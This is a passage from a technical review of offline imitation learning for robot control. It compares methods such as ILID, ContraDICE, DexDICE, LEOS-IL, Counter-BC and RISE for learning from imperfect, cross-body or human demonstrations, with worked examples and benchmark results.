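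This works only if distance in the network's representation reflects similarity of behaviour. Plain distance between states often fails to reflect it, for example when two nearby points are on opposite sides of a maze wall. Using whole stretches helps because the points before and after show which side of the wall the robot is on. When Qu and colleagues shortened the stretches to a single step, performance dropped substantially. But the network learns its representation from the unlabelled data alone. If those data are narrow, it must extrapolate to place an unfamiliar demonstration, and the nearest recordings may not be the most useful.

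TGE was the strongest method in Qu and colleagues' tests with mediocre data. Combined with the reinforcement learning algorithm ReBRAC, it averaged 112 with 200 hidden expert trajectories and 107 with 30, while DILO's average fell from 98 to 67. Qu and colleagues suggest that DILO did better on some of the robot-hand data because those data came from a fairly consistent policy, which may suit ratio-based methods.

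Each of the four methods replaces one assumption with another:

| Method | What it no longer requires | What it relies on instead |
|---|---|---|
| RelaxDICE | Staying close to the dataset's proportions | Recordings of everything the expert does, with a limit on how rare any of it is |
| ReCOIL | A dataset that covers the expert's behaviour | The expert's actions |
| DILO | Coverage, expert actions and a discriminator | Successive states that reveal which action was useful |
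| TGE | Overlap between expert and recorded states | A learned distance that reflects similar behaviour |

### Useful behaviour that doesn't look like the expert's

Recorded steps that lead back to the expert's states can be useful even if they look nothing like the demonstration, but DWBC and ISW-BC give them little weight.

ILID, the method in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, looks for such steps. It first trains a discriminator on states alone and marks every recorded state that looks like one of the expert's. It then selects the $K$ recorded actions before each marked state. Finally, it clones the selected actions together with the demonstration, but ignores selected actions in states where the expert's action is known. Without this rule, the policy would learn from a clumsy pull at the handle as well as the expert's pull, because both lead to an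 open door. Training became unstable when the researchers removed the rule.

The test data were deliberately poor. For the walking and running robots, the learner had one expert demonstration and 1,000 trajectories of random behaviour, with no expert runs mixed in. For the robot hand and the kitchen arm, it had 10 demonstrations each. The table gives the average score for each group of tasks, calculated from the paper's results.

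| Method | Walking and running | Mazes | Robot hand | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 2 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Cloning everything | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DWBC | 37 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| ISW-BC | 38 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| ILID | 56 | 59 | 45 | 38 |

ILID's lead is largest in the mazes, where joining pieces of different recordings should help most. A wandering robot may never complete the route, but it often crosses the route, and each crossing shows how to get back to it from somewhere else. On Hopper, DWBC and ISW-BC both scored slightly higher than ILID.

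These results are better evidence of stitching than the standard benchmark provides, because the learner can't succeed by finding a hidden expert run and cloning it. They don't show that every selected action was useful. If $K$ is 20, an arm that moves aimlessly for 20 steps and then happens to touch the handle would have all 20 movements selected. This did little harm in the experiments, where performance rose with $K$ and then levelled off, for values up to 100. A more basic limit, according to the paper, is that the recordings must reach at least some of the expert's states. If only an expert can reach those states, ILID has nothing to select.

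TAILO also credits actions based on later states, and it doesn't need the expert's actions. But it lacks ILID's rule for conflicts because, without the expert's actions, it can't determine which of two conflicting actions the expert would have chosen.

### A different body

The demonstration may also come from a machine that moves differently from the learner. Ma and colleagues designed three such tests for SMODICE, and Yan and colleagues repeated them with TAILO. The demonstrator is a HalfCheetah with a much shorter torso in the first test and an Ant with one crippled leg in the second. In the third, the demonstrator is a point moving through a maze, the learner is a four-legged robot, and the discriminator receives only the two position coordinates they share. The unlabelled data come from the learner's own, normal body.

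TAILO scored highest on all three. HalfCheetah was the hardest because a cheetah with a normal torso can't physically reach the states of one with a short torso. No dataset from the learner's body, however large, could cover the demonstration.

When the demonstrator and learner have the same body, TAILO's final discriminator treats the lowest-ranked 80% of recordings as purely non-expert. In these tests the bodies differed, so good recordings from the learner's body might also look unlike the demonstration and fall into that 80%. Yan and colleagues therefore kept the positive-unlabelled loss in the second round, because it allows for some expert-like data among the recordings treated as non-expert. This change made a large difference on HalfCheetah. A laboratory could make the same choice without test runs, since it would know that the demonstrator was a different machine.

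These tests score how well the learner performs the task with its own body, which can conflict with accurate imitation. For example, an Ant that perfectly matched its demonstrator would drag a healthy leg. In the Ant and HalfCheetah tests, the unlabelled data include 200 expert trajectories from a normal robot. If the discriminator ranks these closest to the demonstration, the learner will copy a normal gait. This is probably what a person would have wanted from the demonstration, but it happens only because the data include a healthy robot running well. If the data contained only limping robots, the same procedure would produce a limp, and nothing in the demonstration would identify the limp as a defect.

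## Experiments with imperfect experts and added labels

When the Ant with a crippled leg gave the demonstrations, the learner could also use recordings of a healthy robot. Many laboratories have no such recordings. Flaws in the demonstrations are then harder to deal with, because the matching objective treats the expert's behaviour as correct.

Suppose an operator who wants the microwave open pulls the door 90% of the time and pushes it by mistake the other 10%. If this is the only choice in the task, the divergence between the learner's state-action occupancy and the operator's is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,0.9)$, where $p$ is the learner's probability of pulling. The divergence is zero when the learner also pushes 10% of the time. A learner that always pulls has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.105$, about the same as a learner that pushes 26% of the time. Under this objective, never making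 the mistake is therefore about as bad as making it more than twice as often as the operator, and more demonstrations only give a more precise estimate of the operator's error rate.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the learner has no way to improve on the expert without a reward or some other correcting signal. They call this limit a performance ceiling.

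### When a learner can do better than its demonstrator

Random errors can cancel out. Suppose several operators each choose between pulling and pushing, and each errs independently 30% of the time. A learner that takes the majority action errs 16% of the time with five demonstrations and about 2% with 25. A policy that instead reproduces the recorded proportions still errs 30% of the time. If the operators share a bad habit, the majority action is wrong no matter how many operators there are.

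A learner can also combine good segments from different recordings. If one recording has a clean reach and a fumbled pull, and another has a fumbled reach and a clean pull, the two clean halves together are better than either recording. But the learner needs some way to tell which halves are clean, and how often the expert visits a state is a poor guide if the expert fumbles too.

Otherwise, someone has to tell the learner which behaviour is better. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that goals cannot be separated from errors using behaviour alone, so some outside information or assumption is always necessary. The experiments below differ mainly in which information or assumption they add.

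### Rankings of demonstrations

An early way to handle imperfect demonstrations was to rank them. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods, T-REX and D-REX. In T-REX (2019), experts compare demonstrations, and the system learns a reward that scores the better ones higher. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to maximise that reward may outperform every demonstration.

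For example, suppose three recordings open the microwave in 20, 15 and 10 seconds, and a person ranks the fastest one highest. A reward that penalises every second fits this ranking and would give a five-second opening an even higher score. But a reward for fast arm movements could also fit the ranking, and it would give a higher score to an arm that wrenches the door off. The ranking alone therefore doesn't determine what would be better than the best recording.

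D-REX ranks runs without a human judge. It clones the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and ranks the noisier runs lower. This assumes that noise always makes performance worse, which Pan and colleagues note may not hold in complex tasks. If the demonstrator pauses needlessly at the drawer handle, a little noise might shorten the pause and make the run faster. Systematic mistakes also remain, because the clone without noise still makes them and D-REX ranks that clone highest. Neither T-REX nor D-REX is fully offline, because the learner practises in the environment once it has a reward.

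### Examples of what not to do

Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, add a small set of demonstrations that someone has labelled as bad. Their method, ContraDICE, minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^G) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^B),$$

where $d^G$ and $d^B$ are the state-action occupancies of the good and bad demonstrations. The learner moves towards the first and away from the second. Subtracting a divergence could destroy the convexity that DICE methods depend on, but Hoang and colleagues prove that the objective stays convex as long as $\alpha \le 1$. The only part that is not linear in $d^\pi$ is $(1-\alpha)\sum d^\pi \log d^\pi$, which is convex when $1-\alpha$ isn't negative.

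This objective can take the learner past its expert. Suppose again that the expert pulls the door 90% of the time, and that the bad demonstrations pull it only 10% of the time. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mathrm{logit}\,p = \frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}\ln 9.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the learner pushes once in 730 attempts, whereas the expert pushes once in ten.

A careless label can have the opposite effect. Suppose someone labels a set of runs as bad because the arm dropped a cup at the end, although it pulled the door correctly 95% of the time. With the same $\alpha$, the learner then pulls only 81% of the time, which is worse than the expert. The label counts against everything that is more common in the bad runs than in the good ones, including the parts the operator did well. (These figures come from the exact objective. ContraDICE trains a more stable approximation of it.)

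Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets from nine simulated tasks. For each walking or running robot, the learner had one expert trajectory, ten bad trajectories from a random or mediocre policy, and an unlabelled set that combined all of that policy's data with 30 more expert trajectories. ContraDICE's mean normalised score across the 18 datasets was 94.1 with the bad examples and 78.8 without them, compared with 21.2 for SMODICE and about 104 for the experts. In the tasks where they varied the number of bad trajectories, one was enough for good performance.

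On the walking and running robots, the bad examples added about 10 points when the bad data were random and 19 points when they were mediocre. The gain was probably larger with mediocre data because mediocre running is harder to tell from expert running, which makes labelled examples of it more informative. The difference also suggests that the labels mainly helped the learner filter the unlabelled data. The ten bad trajectories came from the same source as the worthless part of that data, and the good demonstration came from a capable expert. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether bad examples can correct an expert's own mistakes, as they do in the microwave calculation.

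Two other methods that used the bad examples did poorly. SafeDICE, an earlier method for avoiding undesirable behaviour, scored 19.5, and a simple adaptation of DWBC scored 9.2. Hoang and colleagues conclude that using bad data naively can harm learning. That may be right, but they did not run DWBC without the bad examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much those examples contributed to its low score. ContraDICE assumes that the labels are correct, and Hoang and colleagues leave noisy labels to future work.

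### Language critiques

*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a short text to every recorded action. Like a label of "good" or "bad", the text says whether the action is a good one, but it also describes how far the task has progressed and how the movement should change. For each task, a set of rules computes quantities such as the distance to an object and the state of the gripper, then picks suitable phrases, so neither a person nor a language model writes the texts from scratch.

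Yang and colleagues next fine-tune a language model to predict the text from the state and action. They freeze this model, which they call the captioner, and train a policy on the expert data with an ordinary imitation loss plus a critique loss,

$$\max\big(0,\ L(\pi) - L(\pi_E)\big).$$

Here $L(\pi_E)$ measures how unlikely the expert's texts are under the captioner given the expert's actions, and $L(\pi)$ measures how unlikely they are given the learner's actions. Suppose the text for an expert's pull has a probability of 0.6 given the pull and 0.05 given the learner's push. Ignoring the averaging over words, the loss for this step is $\ln(0.6/0.05) \approx 2.5$, and it falls to zero if the learner pulls too.

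The texts contain corrections, but the loss does not train the learner to follow them. Suppose the expert pushes by mistake and the text says that the arm should pull instead. The captioner assigns this text a high probability when the arm is pushing, so the learner lowers its loss by pushing too. In effect, the loss favours behaviour that would draw the same criticism as the expert's. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' theorem, which bounds the gap between the learner and the expert but does not establish whether the learner can exceed the expert.

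The theorem also requires the texts to distinguish between different actions, but not to be correct. Rules that consistently swapped "good" and "bad" would still meet this condition. Vague rules would fail it because they give a pull and a push the same description, so the critique loss carries no information about which one the expert chose.

Yang and colleagues report that two versions of their method, one built on behavioural cloning and one on a diffusion policy, outperformed DemoDICE, DWBC and several offline reinforcement learning methods on eight simulated tasks. The gains were largest on long tasks, tasks with several valid solutions and precise manipulation. They found that the method still worked when the expert set was imperfect. Given how the loss works, this robustness probably comes from the good actions in that set rather than from critiques that corrected the bad ones. The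 programmer who wrote the rules also put much knowledge about each task into them, which DemoDICE and DWBC did not have, and this may explain part of the improvement.

### One expert for speed and another for safety

Sometimes each available expert is good at only one thing. DexDICE, a method by Seo and colleagues, imitates a fast expert but keeps to the state-action pairs that a safe expert uses.

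Suppose the arm can reach the microwave by a slow route, a quick route that is clear, or a quick route that grazes a glass. The fast expert takes these routes 1%, 29% and 70% of the time, and the safe expert 90%, 10% and 0%. DexDICE's ideal solution removes the third route and keeps the fast expert's proportions for the other two, so the learner takes the clear quick route 97% of the time. A learner that minimised the equally weighted sum of its KL divergences from the two experts would take that route only 64% of the time, because the safe expert usually takes the slow one.

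Seo and colleagues checked this in an 11-by-11 grid with unsafe zones, where both versions can be solved exactly. As the safe expert got worse at reaching the goal, the version with the KL penalty got worse too, while DexDICE's constraint kept returns high and costs low. They used the hidden reward and cost to choose the best setting for each version, so the results show what each kind of constraint allows, and a user without those numbers might not do as well.

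The main test used 38 simulated tasks, in which the learner had ten fast runs, ten safe runs and a large unlabelled archive. A run counted as fast if its return was high enough to rank in the top tenth of safe runs, and as safe if its total cost was below a limit of 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task. DexDICE stayed within the cost limit on 31 tasks, and on 19 of those it had the best or joint-best return among the methods that also stayed within it. A version of DemoDICE with a penalty for departing from the safe expert stayed within the limit on 32 tasks, but was best on only nine. On a scale from 0 to 1, DexDICE's average return was 0.45 and this DemoDICE version's was 0.32. Cloning the fast expert gave a return of 0.55 but met the limit on only five tasks. DexDICE is thus no safer than this version of DemoDICE, but it gets more done within the limit, as the route example suggests.

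The theorem behind DexDICE promises more than these experiments can confirm. It states that, with high probability, an ideal policy never enters the unsafe region. One of its assumptions is that every step in the safe demonstrations is safe, whereas the benchmark's safe runs may include unsafe steps as long as their total cost is below the limit. The theorem also requires the share of safe steps that the classifier rejects, $\kappa$, to exceed

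$$\kappa_0 + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n_S}},$$

where $\kappa_0$ is the share of safe steps that even a perfect classifier would score low, $n_S$ is the number of independent safe steps and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. With 10,000 independent steps and a 5% chance of failure, the second term alone is 0.0136. Seo and colleagues used $\kappa = 0.01$. They also point out that the trained policy gives some probability to every action, so it cannot satisfy the constraint exactly.

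Wrong safety labels look especially dangerous for this kind of constraint because it ignores how often the safe expert uses each pair. In the exact version, a single unsafe step in the safe data would let the learner repeat that step indefinitely. In practice, the classifier reduces this risk. When Seo and colleagues replaced some of the safe demonstrations with unsafe ones on one task, both DexDICE and the DemoDICE version kept a high return and a low cost under moderate corruption. In a separate test on six tasks, they labelled runs as safe if their cost was up to 1.5 times the limit, and the learned policies still stayed within the real limit.

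Too little data caused clearer failures. DexDICE struggled when it had only two safe demonstrations. It also struggled when no more than 5% of the fast expert's runs were safe, because hardly any behaviour was then common to both experts.

### Demonstrators of unknown quality

The methods so far need somebody to sort the demonstrations. Pan and colleagues try to infer their quality from who made them. Their method, LEOS-IL, models the data from demonstrator $i$ as a mixture,

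$$\rho_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\,\rho^*(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\,\rho^{\text{sub}}(s,a),$$

where $\rho^*$ is the occupancy of a good policy, $\rho^{\text{sub}}$ is that of a flawed one and $\alpha_i$ is the demonstrator's unknown expertise. Everyone shares the same two policies and differs only in the proportions.

The learner can use these differences in proportion. If one demonstrator has an expertise of 0.9 and another 0.1, a step that only the good policy would take is nine times as common in the first demonstrator's data. LEOS-IL trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each step and converts its output into a score for how likely the step is to be good. It then estimates each demonstrator's $\alpha_i$ as the share of their steps that score above one half, and repeats the process with the new estimates.

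The data cannot show which of the two policies is the good one. If we swap the policies and replace every $\alpha_i$ with $1-\alpha_i$, the mixtures stay the same. This is a small, concrete case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Pan and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by asking an expert to judge a few recorded steps. They used five questions in the main experiments, but found that one worked about as well.

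The experiments tested the method on data from six simulated demonstrators, who provided 5,000 steps each. Expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test, so half the data were flawed, and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other, so 90% were flawed. The table gives average returns from the second, harder test. RIL is an earlier method that assumes most of the data are good. GAIL is a standard online imitation method, which here received only the good steps.

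| Robot | Flawed policy | Cloning all the data | RIL | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good steps only | Good policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,266 | 1,473 | 2 | 5,932 | 5,542 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,030 | 3,754 | 964 | 7,335 | 9,194 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 28 | 45 | 195 | 244 | 340 |
| Walker2d | 554 | 437 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 | 5,639 |

Cloning ended up close to the flawed policy, which produced most of the data. RIL did even worse on two of the robots, and it also failed when half the data were good, with a return of 102 on Ant against 6,085 for LEOS-IL. Pan and colleagues attribute this to RIL's assumption that most of the data are good. LEOS-IL picked out the best behaviour in the data and did far better than both, but it never matched the good policy.

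LEOS-IL is only partly offline. Its first stage uses recordings alone, and in the harder test only 43% to 79% of the steps it labelled as good were good. In the second stage, the learner practises in the simulator with the scores as its reward, while LEOS-IL keeps refining them. This raised the share of correct "good" labels to between 88% and 99.9%. On Ant, leaving out the second-stage relabelling cut the return to 3,316.

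The method also requires a rough estimate of the fraction of steps that are good. Pan and colleagues set this fraction to its true value, but a laboratory with unsorted recordings would have to guess it. On Ant, where the true value was 10%, a setting of 5% did no noticeable harm, but 20% reduced the return from 5,932 to 1,757. The method was just as sensitive to another setting, the level of expertise to expect. In the harder test, the first stage classified 90% of the steps correctly at the default of 0.5, but only 20% at 0.6.

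Cloning did poorly partly because of when training stopped. In the easier Swimmer test, the last five versions of the cloned policy averaged 21, but the best version during training scored 329, above LEOS-IL's 305. An offline learner could not have picked that version, because that required the hidden reward, but the recordings contained enough information for cloning to work.

### Flaws that are easy to filter

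The flawed data in these studies come mostly from policies that never performed the task well. Pan and colleagues take theirs from an early checkpoint, a copy of a policy saved near the start of its training. Hoang and colleagues take the bad trajectories for the walking and running robots from random or mediocre policies. For their tests of data quality, Seo and colleagues mix the best policies with others that earn about half as much reward.

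Pan and colleagues criticise earlier work for modelling mistakes as random noise, since people usually have particular weaknesses rather than acting randomly overall. One such method, ILEED, estimates each demonstrator's skill but treats unskilled behaviour as nearly random. In Pan and colleagues' tests, it did about as badly as plain cloning. An early training checkpoint is a more realistic model of an imperfect expert than random noise because its errors have a pattern.

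The simulated error may still be much easier to filter than human error. When expertise varied widely, the first stage of LEOS-IL classified at least 99.9% of the steps correctly, so the good and flawed policies must have behaved very differently. A beginner's gait probably takes a robot through states that a good gait avoids, whereas a skilled operator with one bad habit mostly visits the right states and acts correctly in them. The model also draws each step from either the good policy or the flawed one, so its demonstrators never make a mistake and then recover from it, as people often do.

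An error that everyone makes is harder still to correct. Suppose all the operators, good and bad, let go of the microwave door before it is fully open. Knowing who made each recording doesn't help, because the error is equally common in everyone's data. Labelled examples of random flailing don't help either, since they differ from the good demonstrations in nearly every other way. To help, a label would have to address the error itself, for instance by ranking a run with a fully open door above one where the door is ajar. Such a ranking requires at least one recording of a fully open door.

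### The learner's own experience

A learner that can practise and receives a reward doesn't need a recording of the right behaviour. DIIQN, an algorithm by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, uses such a learner, so it isn't an offline method. It starts from an expert's states without the actions. The learner explores the environment, works out from its own attempts which actions would produce the expert's changes of state, and collects rewards. It keeps comparing its own performance with the quality of the expert's guidance, and follows whichever looks better.

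If the demonstrations are poor, the learner can stop relying on them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis report that DIIQN achieved returns up to 130% higher than DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns without demonstrations, and consistently outperformed earlier methods of its kind, which cannot perform better than the expert. An extended version handles experts whose available actions differ from the learner's, and it learned up to 64% faster than the methods they compared it with.

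The 130% is DIIQN's gain over learning without an expert, not its margin over the expert. DIIQN also did not have to learn the goal from the demonstrations, because the reward already specified it. To use the same approach, the kitchen laboratory would have to let the arm practise on the microwave and score every attempt, so someone would first have to define what counts as opening the door well.

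## Evidence from human demonstrators and physical robots

The imperfect experts in the previous section were mostly trained policies. Unlike those policies, people lose concentration and press the wrong button, and their next movement may depend on something the robot did not record. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested how much this affects learning in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, and several later studies reuse their data.

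### Operators of differing skill

Six people remotely controlled simulated robot arms. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each gave 50 demonstrations per task. For comparison, Mandlekar and colleagues collected machine data on the two easiest tasks by running copies of a reinforcement learning policy saved at various points in its training. The table gives success rates in percent for moving a can between bins and fitting a square nut onto a rod. BCQ and CQL are offline reinforcement learning algorithms, which also received a reward for completing the task.

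| Method | Can, machine data | Can, six people | Square nut, six people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 65 | 86 | 53 |
| Cloning with memory | 69 | 100 | 78 |
| BCQ | 75 | 63 | 14 |
| CQL | 1 | 22 | 1 |

BCQ performed best of these methods on the machine data but far worse than both kinds of cloning on the human data. Most benchmarks at the time used machine data, so they were a misleading guide to which methods would suit human demonstrations.

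Memory helped because people don't act on the current view alone. The pause at the drawer handle is one example, and Mandlekar and colleagues say the control device and the operator's earlier actions also influence what people do. Memory also changed the effect of poor data. On the square nut, adding 100 demonstrations from the inexperienced pair to 100 from the experienced pair lowered the success rate from 59% to 47% for plain cloning, but raised it from 66% to 73% for cloning with memory. This is possibly because recent movements show which operator's style the robot is following, so the network doesn't have to average a clumsy approach with a clean one.

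In another test, one operator moved the can correctly from 100 starting positions and deliberately threw it out of the bin from the same 100. BCQ and CQL were trained with a reward that marked which runs had succeeded, but they succeeded only 45% and 6% of the time. Behavioural cloning with memory, which copied good and bad runs alike, succeeded 70% of the time, so correctly labelling every run doesn't guarantee that an algorithm can use the labels.

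### Low loss and finished tasks

In supervised learning, practitioners usually keep the version of a model with the lowest *validation loss*, its average error on examples held out from training. Mandlekar and colleagues found that this worked badly for robot policies. Success rates were 10% to 100% below that of the best version from the same training run, whether they kept the version with the lowest validation loss or the last one. A summary on the Stanford AI Lab website gives a range of 50% to 100% for validation loss alone.

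*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, explains why the two measures can give different results. A task is complete when the right physical effects have occurred, and a robot can make plausible movements without producing them. For instance, it may close its gripper without holding anything.

The average also gives every step the same importance. Suppose a run has 190 steps of carrying and 10 of grasping. One policy has an error of 0.10 throughout. Another has an error of 0.05 while carrying and 0.60 while grasping, for a lower average of about 0.08, but it drops the can. *TSD* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also treats some steps as more important than others. It separates precise and agile movements from the more common transitional ones, using how finely the hand moves within a small space and how sharply it turns. In simulation and on real robots,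 policies trained on data condensed this way did as well as or better than policies trained on all the data, while using 25% less on average. This qualifies the 2021 finding that harder tasks benefit from more human data, because some parts of a demonstration matter much more than others.

In simulation, Mandlekar and colleagues avoided the selection problem by testing the policy at regular intervals during training and reporting the best result. This somewhat inflates the simulated scores. Each training run with numerical states had 40 tests of 50 attempts. If the policy's true success rate were 70% at every test, the best of the 40 results would average about 83% by luck alone.

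Only the final policy was tested on a real arm, 30 times per task, after training on 200 demonstrations from one operator. It lifted a cube 29 times and moved a can 22 times, but assembled a frame and hung a tool on it only once. The corresponding policy in simulation succeeded at the tool task 67% of the time. With 22 successes in 30 trials, the true success rate for the can task could plausibly be from 56% to 86%. Without the wrist camera, success on that task fell to 43%.

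In simulation, adding the hand's velocity or the joint readings to the numerical state cut success rates by a relative 49% to 88%. Mandlekar and colleagues suspect that the policies overfit to information the task doesn't need. The hand's velocity also nearly determines the previous command, so the copycat shortcut described earlier may have contributed.

### Modelling what the person meant

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, try to recover the action a person intended instead of the one they performed. They write each recorded action as

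$$a = a^* + \epsilon,$$

where $a^*$ is the intended action and $\epsilon$ is an error whose distribution is unknown and may depend on the state. The aim is to learn the policy that produces $a^*$, although the data contain only $a$.

Weighted cloning can reduce the influence of a bad action, but it has nothing to put in its place. Sagheb and Losey's method, Counter-BC, therefore surrounds each recorded action with a set of alternatives the person might have meant,

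$$C(s,a) = \{a' : \|a'-a\| \le \Delta\},$$

where the designer chooses the radius $\Delta$. The loss is

$$\sum_{(s,a)}\;\sum_{a'\in C(s,a)} -\,\hat\pi(a'\mid s)\,\log\pi(a'\mid s),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy restricted to the set and rescaled to add up to 1. If $m$ is the total probability that the policy gives to the set, each recorded step contributes

$$H(\hat\pi) - \log m.$$

The entropy $H$ measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the alternatives, and $-\log m$ penalises probability placed outside the set. The loss is therefore lowest when the policy puts all its probability on one action within the radius.

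Suppose the set contains a slow pull, which the operator performed, and a slightly faster one. A policy that gives each pull a probability of 0.45 has a loss of 0.80. A policy that gives 0.9 to either pull and zero to the other has a loss of 0.11, even if the operator performed the pull that got zero.

The choice depends on the neighbouring states, because a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Suppose an operator means to move sideways at 0.3 each time the arm passes a certain point, but the recorded speeds are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With $\Delta = 0.3$, the sets of speeds within $\Delta$ of each recording overlap between 0.2 and 0.4, so any single speed in that range satisfies all three. With enough data, ordinary cloning would also centre on 0.3, but it would reproduce the operator's variation, and with little data it would follow individual errors.

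The radius $\Delta$ sets how far the learner may depart from the recorded actions. At $\Delta = 0$, Counter-BC is ordinary behaviour cloning. With a very large radius, any deterministic policy has minimal loss, whatever the person demonstrated. Sagheb and Losey scale actions to a maximum length of 1 and recommend a radius from 0.2 for skilled teachers to 0.5 for novices. They have no automatic way to choose the radius, and setting it too large can make Counter-BC perform worse than ordinary behaviour cloning.

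### The assumption about human error

Counter-BC assumes that people's intentions vary less than their actions. The learner can therefore remove errors that vary from moment to moment as unnecessary complexity, but a constant error looks like part of the intention. If the joystick in the example drifts and adds 0.3 to every command, the recorded speeds are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the sets overlap between 0.5 and 0.7, which excludes the intended 0.3. Widening the radius to 0.5 extends the overlap to 0.3–0.9, which just includes the intended speed, but the learner has no reason to choose it.

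The method can also remove deliberate behaviour. An operator may jiggle a stiff microwave door irregularly because the door needs it, but a policy that favours steady commands could smooth the jiggling out. Where people pass an obstacle on either side, Counter-BC will probably learn only one side, which Sagheb and Losey regard as a limitation. They also require all teachers to share one intention, since the method would probably learn only one task if people demonstrated different ones.

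Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that simplicity can't separate goals from mistakes still applies, but Counter-BC narrows the possibilities by assuming that the intended action lies within $\Delta$ of the recorded one. If full-speed pulling and pushing are commands of 1 and −1, a $\Delta$ of 0.5 rules out an operator who pulls while meaning to push. The method depends heavily on this assumption, which the recordings can't confirm. The assumption also prevents the method from directly correcting larger errors, such as pressing the wrong button.

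### Tests with people

Sagheb and Losey recruited 20 students to drive two simulated vehicles, balance a simulated pole on a cart, and use a joystick to play air hockey with a real robot arm. Counter-BC generally learned better policies from the simulated demonstrations than the alternatives did. On the can data from Mandlekar and colleagues' six operators, its success rate was, in relative terms, 21% higher than plain cloning's and 15% higher than that of cloning with memory. Memory therefore helped much less here than in the 2021 study, where its advantage was strong, although the two studies trained different networks on different amounts of data.

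With synthetic teachers, Counter-BC's advantage grew as the errors got larger. It did less well when the teacher was usually exactly right and only occasionally wrong. In those cases, BCND, a method that favours the most common actions, sometimes beat it.

For air hockey, each student gave two minutes of demonstrations, including misses and off-centre hits. The researchers pooled the demonstrations and trained policies on random samples of 200 to 3,200 recorded steps, or 10 to 160 seconds of play. They trained and tested each method ten times at each of five sample sizes. Counter-BC hit the puck more often than plain cloning, BCND and a method that estimates how reliable the demonstrations are in each state, and it took less time per hit. All these differences were statistically significant. The reliability-weighting method moved the arm about as little per hit as Counter-BC did, but only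 because the arm tended to stay near its starting position and often missed.

The 50 runs make it unlikely that a lucky sample of training data produced the result. But every run drew on the same 20 students, so the study gives good evidence that Counter-BC copes with these students' errors on this task, and weaker evidence about other people or other controls.

### Adding non-expert data on a real arm

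Counter-BC treats all of its data as attempts at the same task. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem closer to the kitchen laboratory's. Its method, RISE, combines expert demonstrations, including the actions, with failed attempts or aimless handling of the same objects.

RISE gives every expert step a reward of 1 and every other step a reward of 0, then applies offline reinforcement learning. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that could follow expert steps indefinitely would get a return of 100. A state 10 non-expert steps away from them has a value of about 90, and a state 50 steps away about 61. RISE therefore favours recorded movements that lead back quickly to something the expert did. Unlike SMODICE, RISE needs no discriminator, but it also gives a reward of 0 to any good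 run in the non-expert data.

Reinforcement learning alone was not enough because the underlying algorithm, IDQL, chooses only among actions that its model of the data proposes. Recorded states hardly ever repeat exactly, and the model had fitted each one so closely that it often failed to propose the useful action. Huang and colleagues widened the range of proposals by adding a penalty that makes the model respond more smoothly to changes in the state, and by allowing actions recorded in one scene to be used in others that look similar.

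The RISE experiments used a Franka arm for three tasks: placing a lampshade on its stand, inserting a table leg into a hole, and folding and stacking a cloth. The non-expert data were failed insertions for the table leg and random handling for the other two tasks. ILID, described earlier, selects recorded actions that lead to expert states.

| | Lampshade | Table leg | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert / other recordings | 225 / 276 | 50 / 150 | 50 / 50 |
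| Trials per method | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Cloning the expert data | 17.5% | 25% | 0% |
| Cloning everything | 45% | 0% | 8% |
| ILID | 57.5% | 30% | 12% |
| IDQL | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| RISE | 82.5% | 50% | 24% |

The lampshade task gave the clearest result, with 33 successes against 7 for cloning the expert data. It tested recovery, since the expert demonstrations started from a small area of the table and the trials started from a much larger one. Cloning all the data helped on this task because moving the lampshade around is useful in itself, but it ruined the table-leg policy, which learned from 150 failed attempts to insert the leg.

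The smaller differences are less certain. RISE inserted the leg 20 times and ILID 12 times, but if the methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. On the cloth task, the difference was six successes to IDQL's four. If two methods truly succeed 50% and 30% of the time, a laboratory needs about 93 trials of each for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

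In simulation, where each result combined three training runs with 100 trials, RISE had the highest average on all eight tests. One test, on the square nut task, used 20 expert demonstrations and, as the non-expert data, 80 demonstrations from Mandlekar and colleagues' inexperienced operators. RISE succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 34% for cloning all the data and 8% for cloning only the expert data. This revises the pessimistic result of 2021. Offline reinforcement learning can therefore gain from clumsy human data, at least with a different algorithm and a separate set of expert demonstrations as a target.

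On a threading task that required high precision, success rose only from 17% to 23%. Huang and colleagues warn that smoothing reduces precision, so someone has to know where a task needs it. They also tuned the action-exchange rule separately for each task.

RISE can also learn from its own attempts. Its success rate with the lampshade rose from 20% to 60% after two rounds of adding successful attempts to the expert data and failed ones to the rest of the data. This requires someone to judge whether each attempt succeeded, which adds information about the goal that wasn't in the demonstrations.

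### Self-improvement and adaptation, so far in simulation

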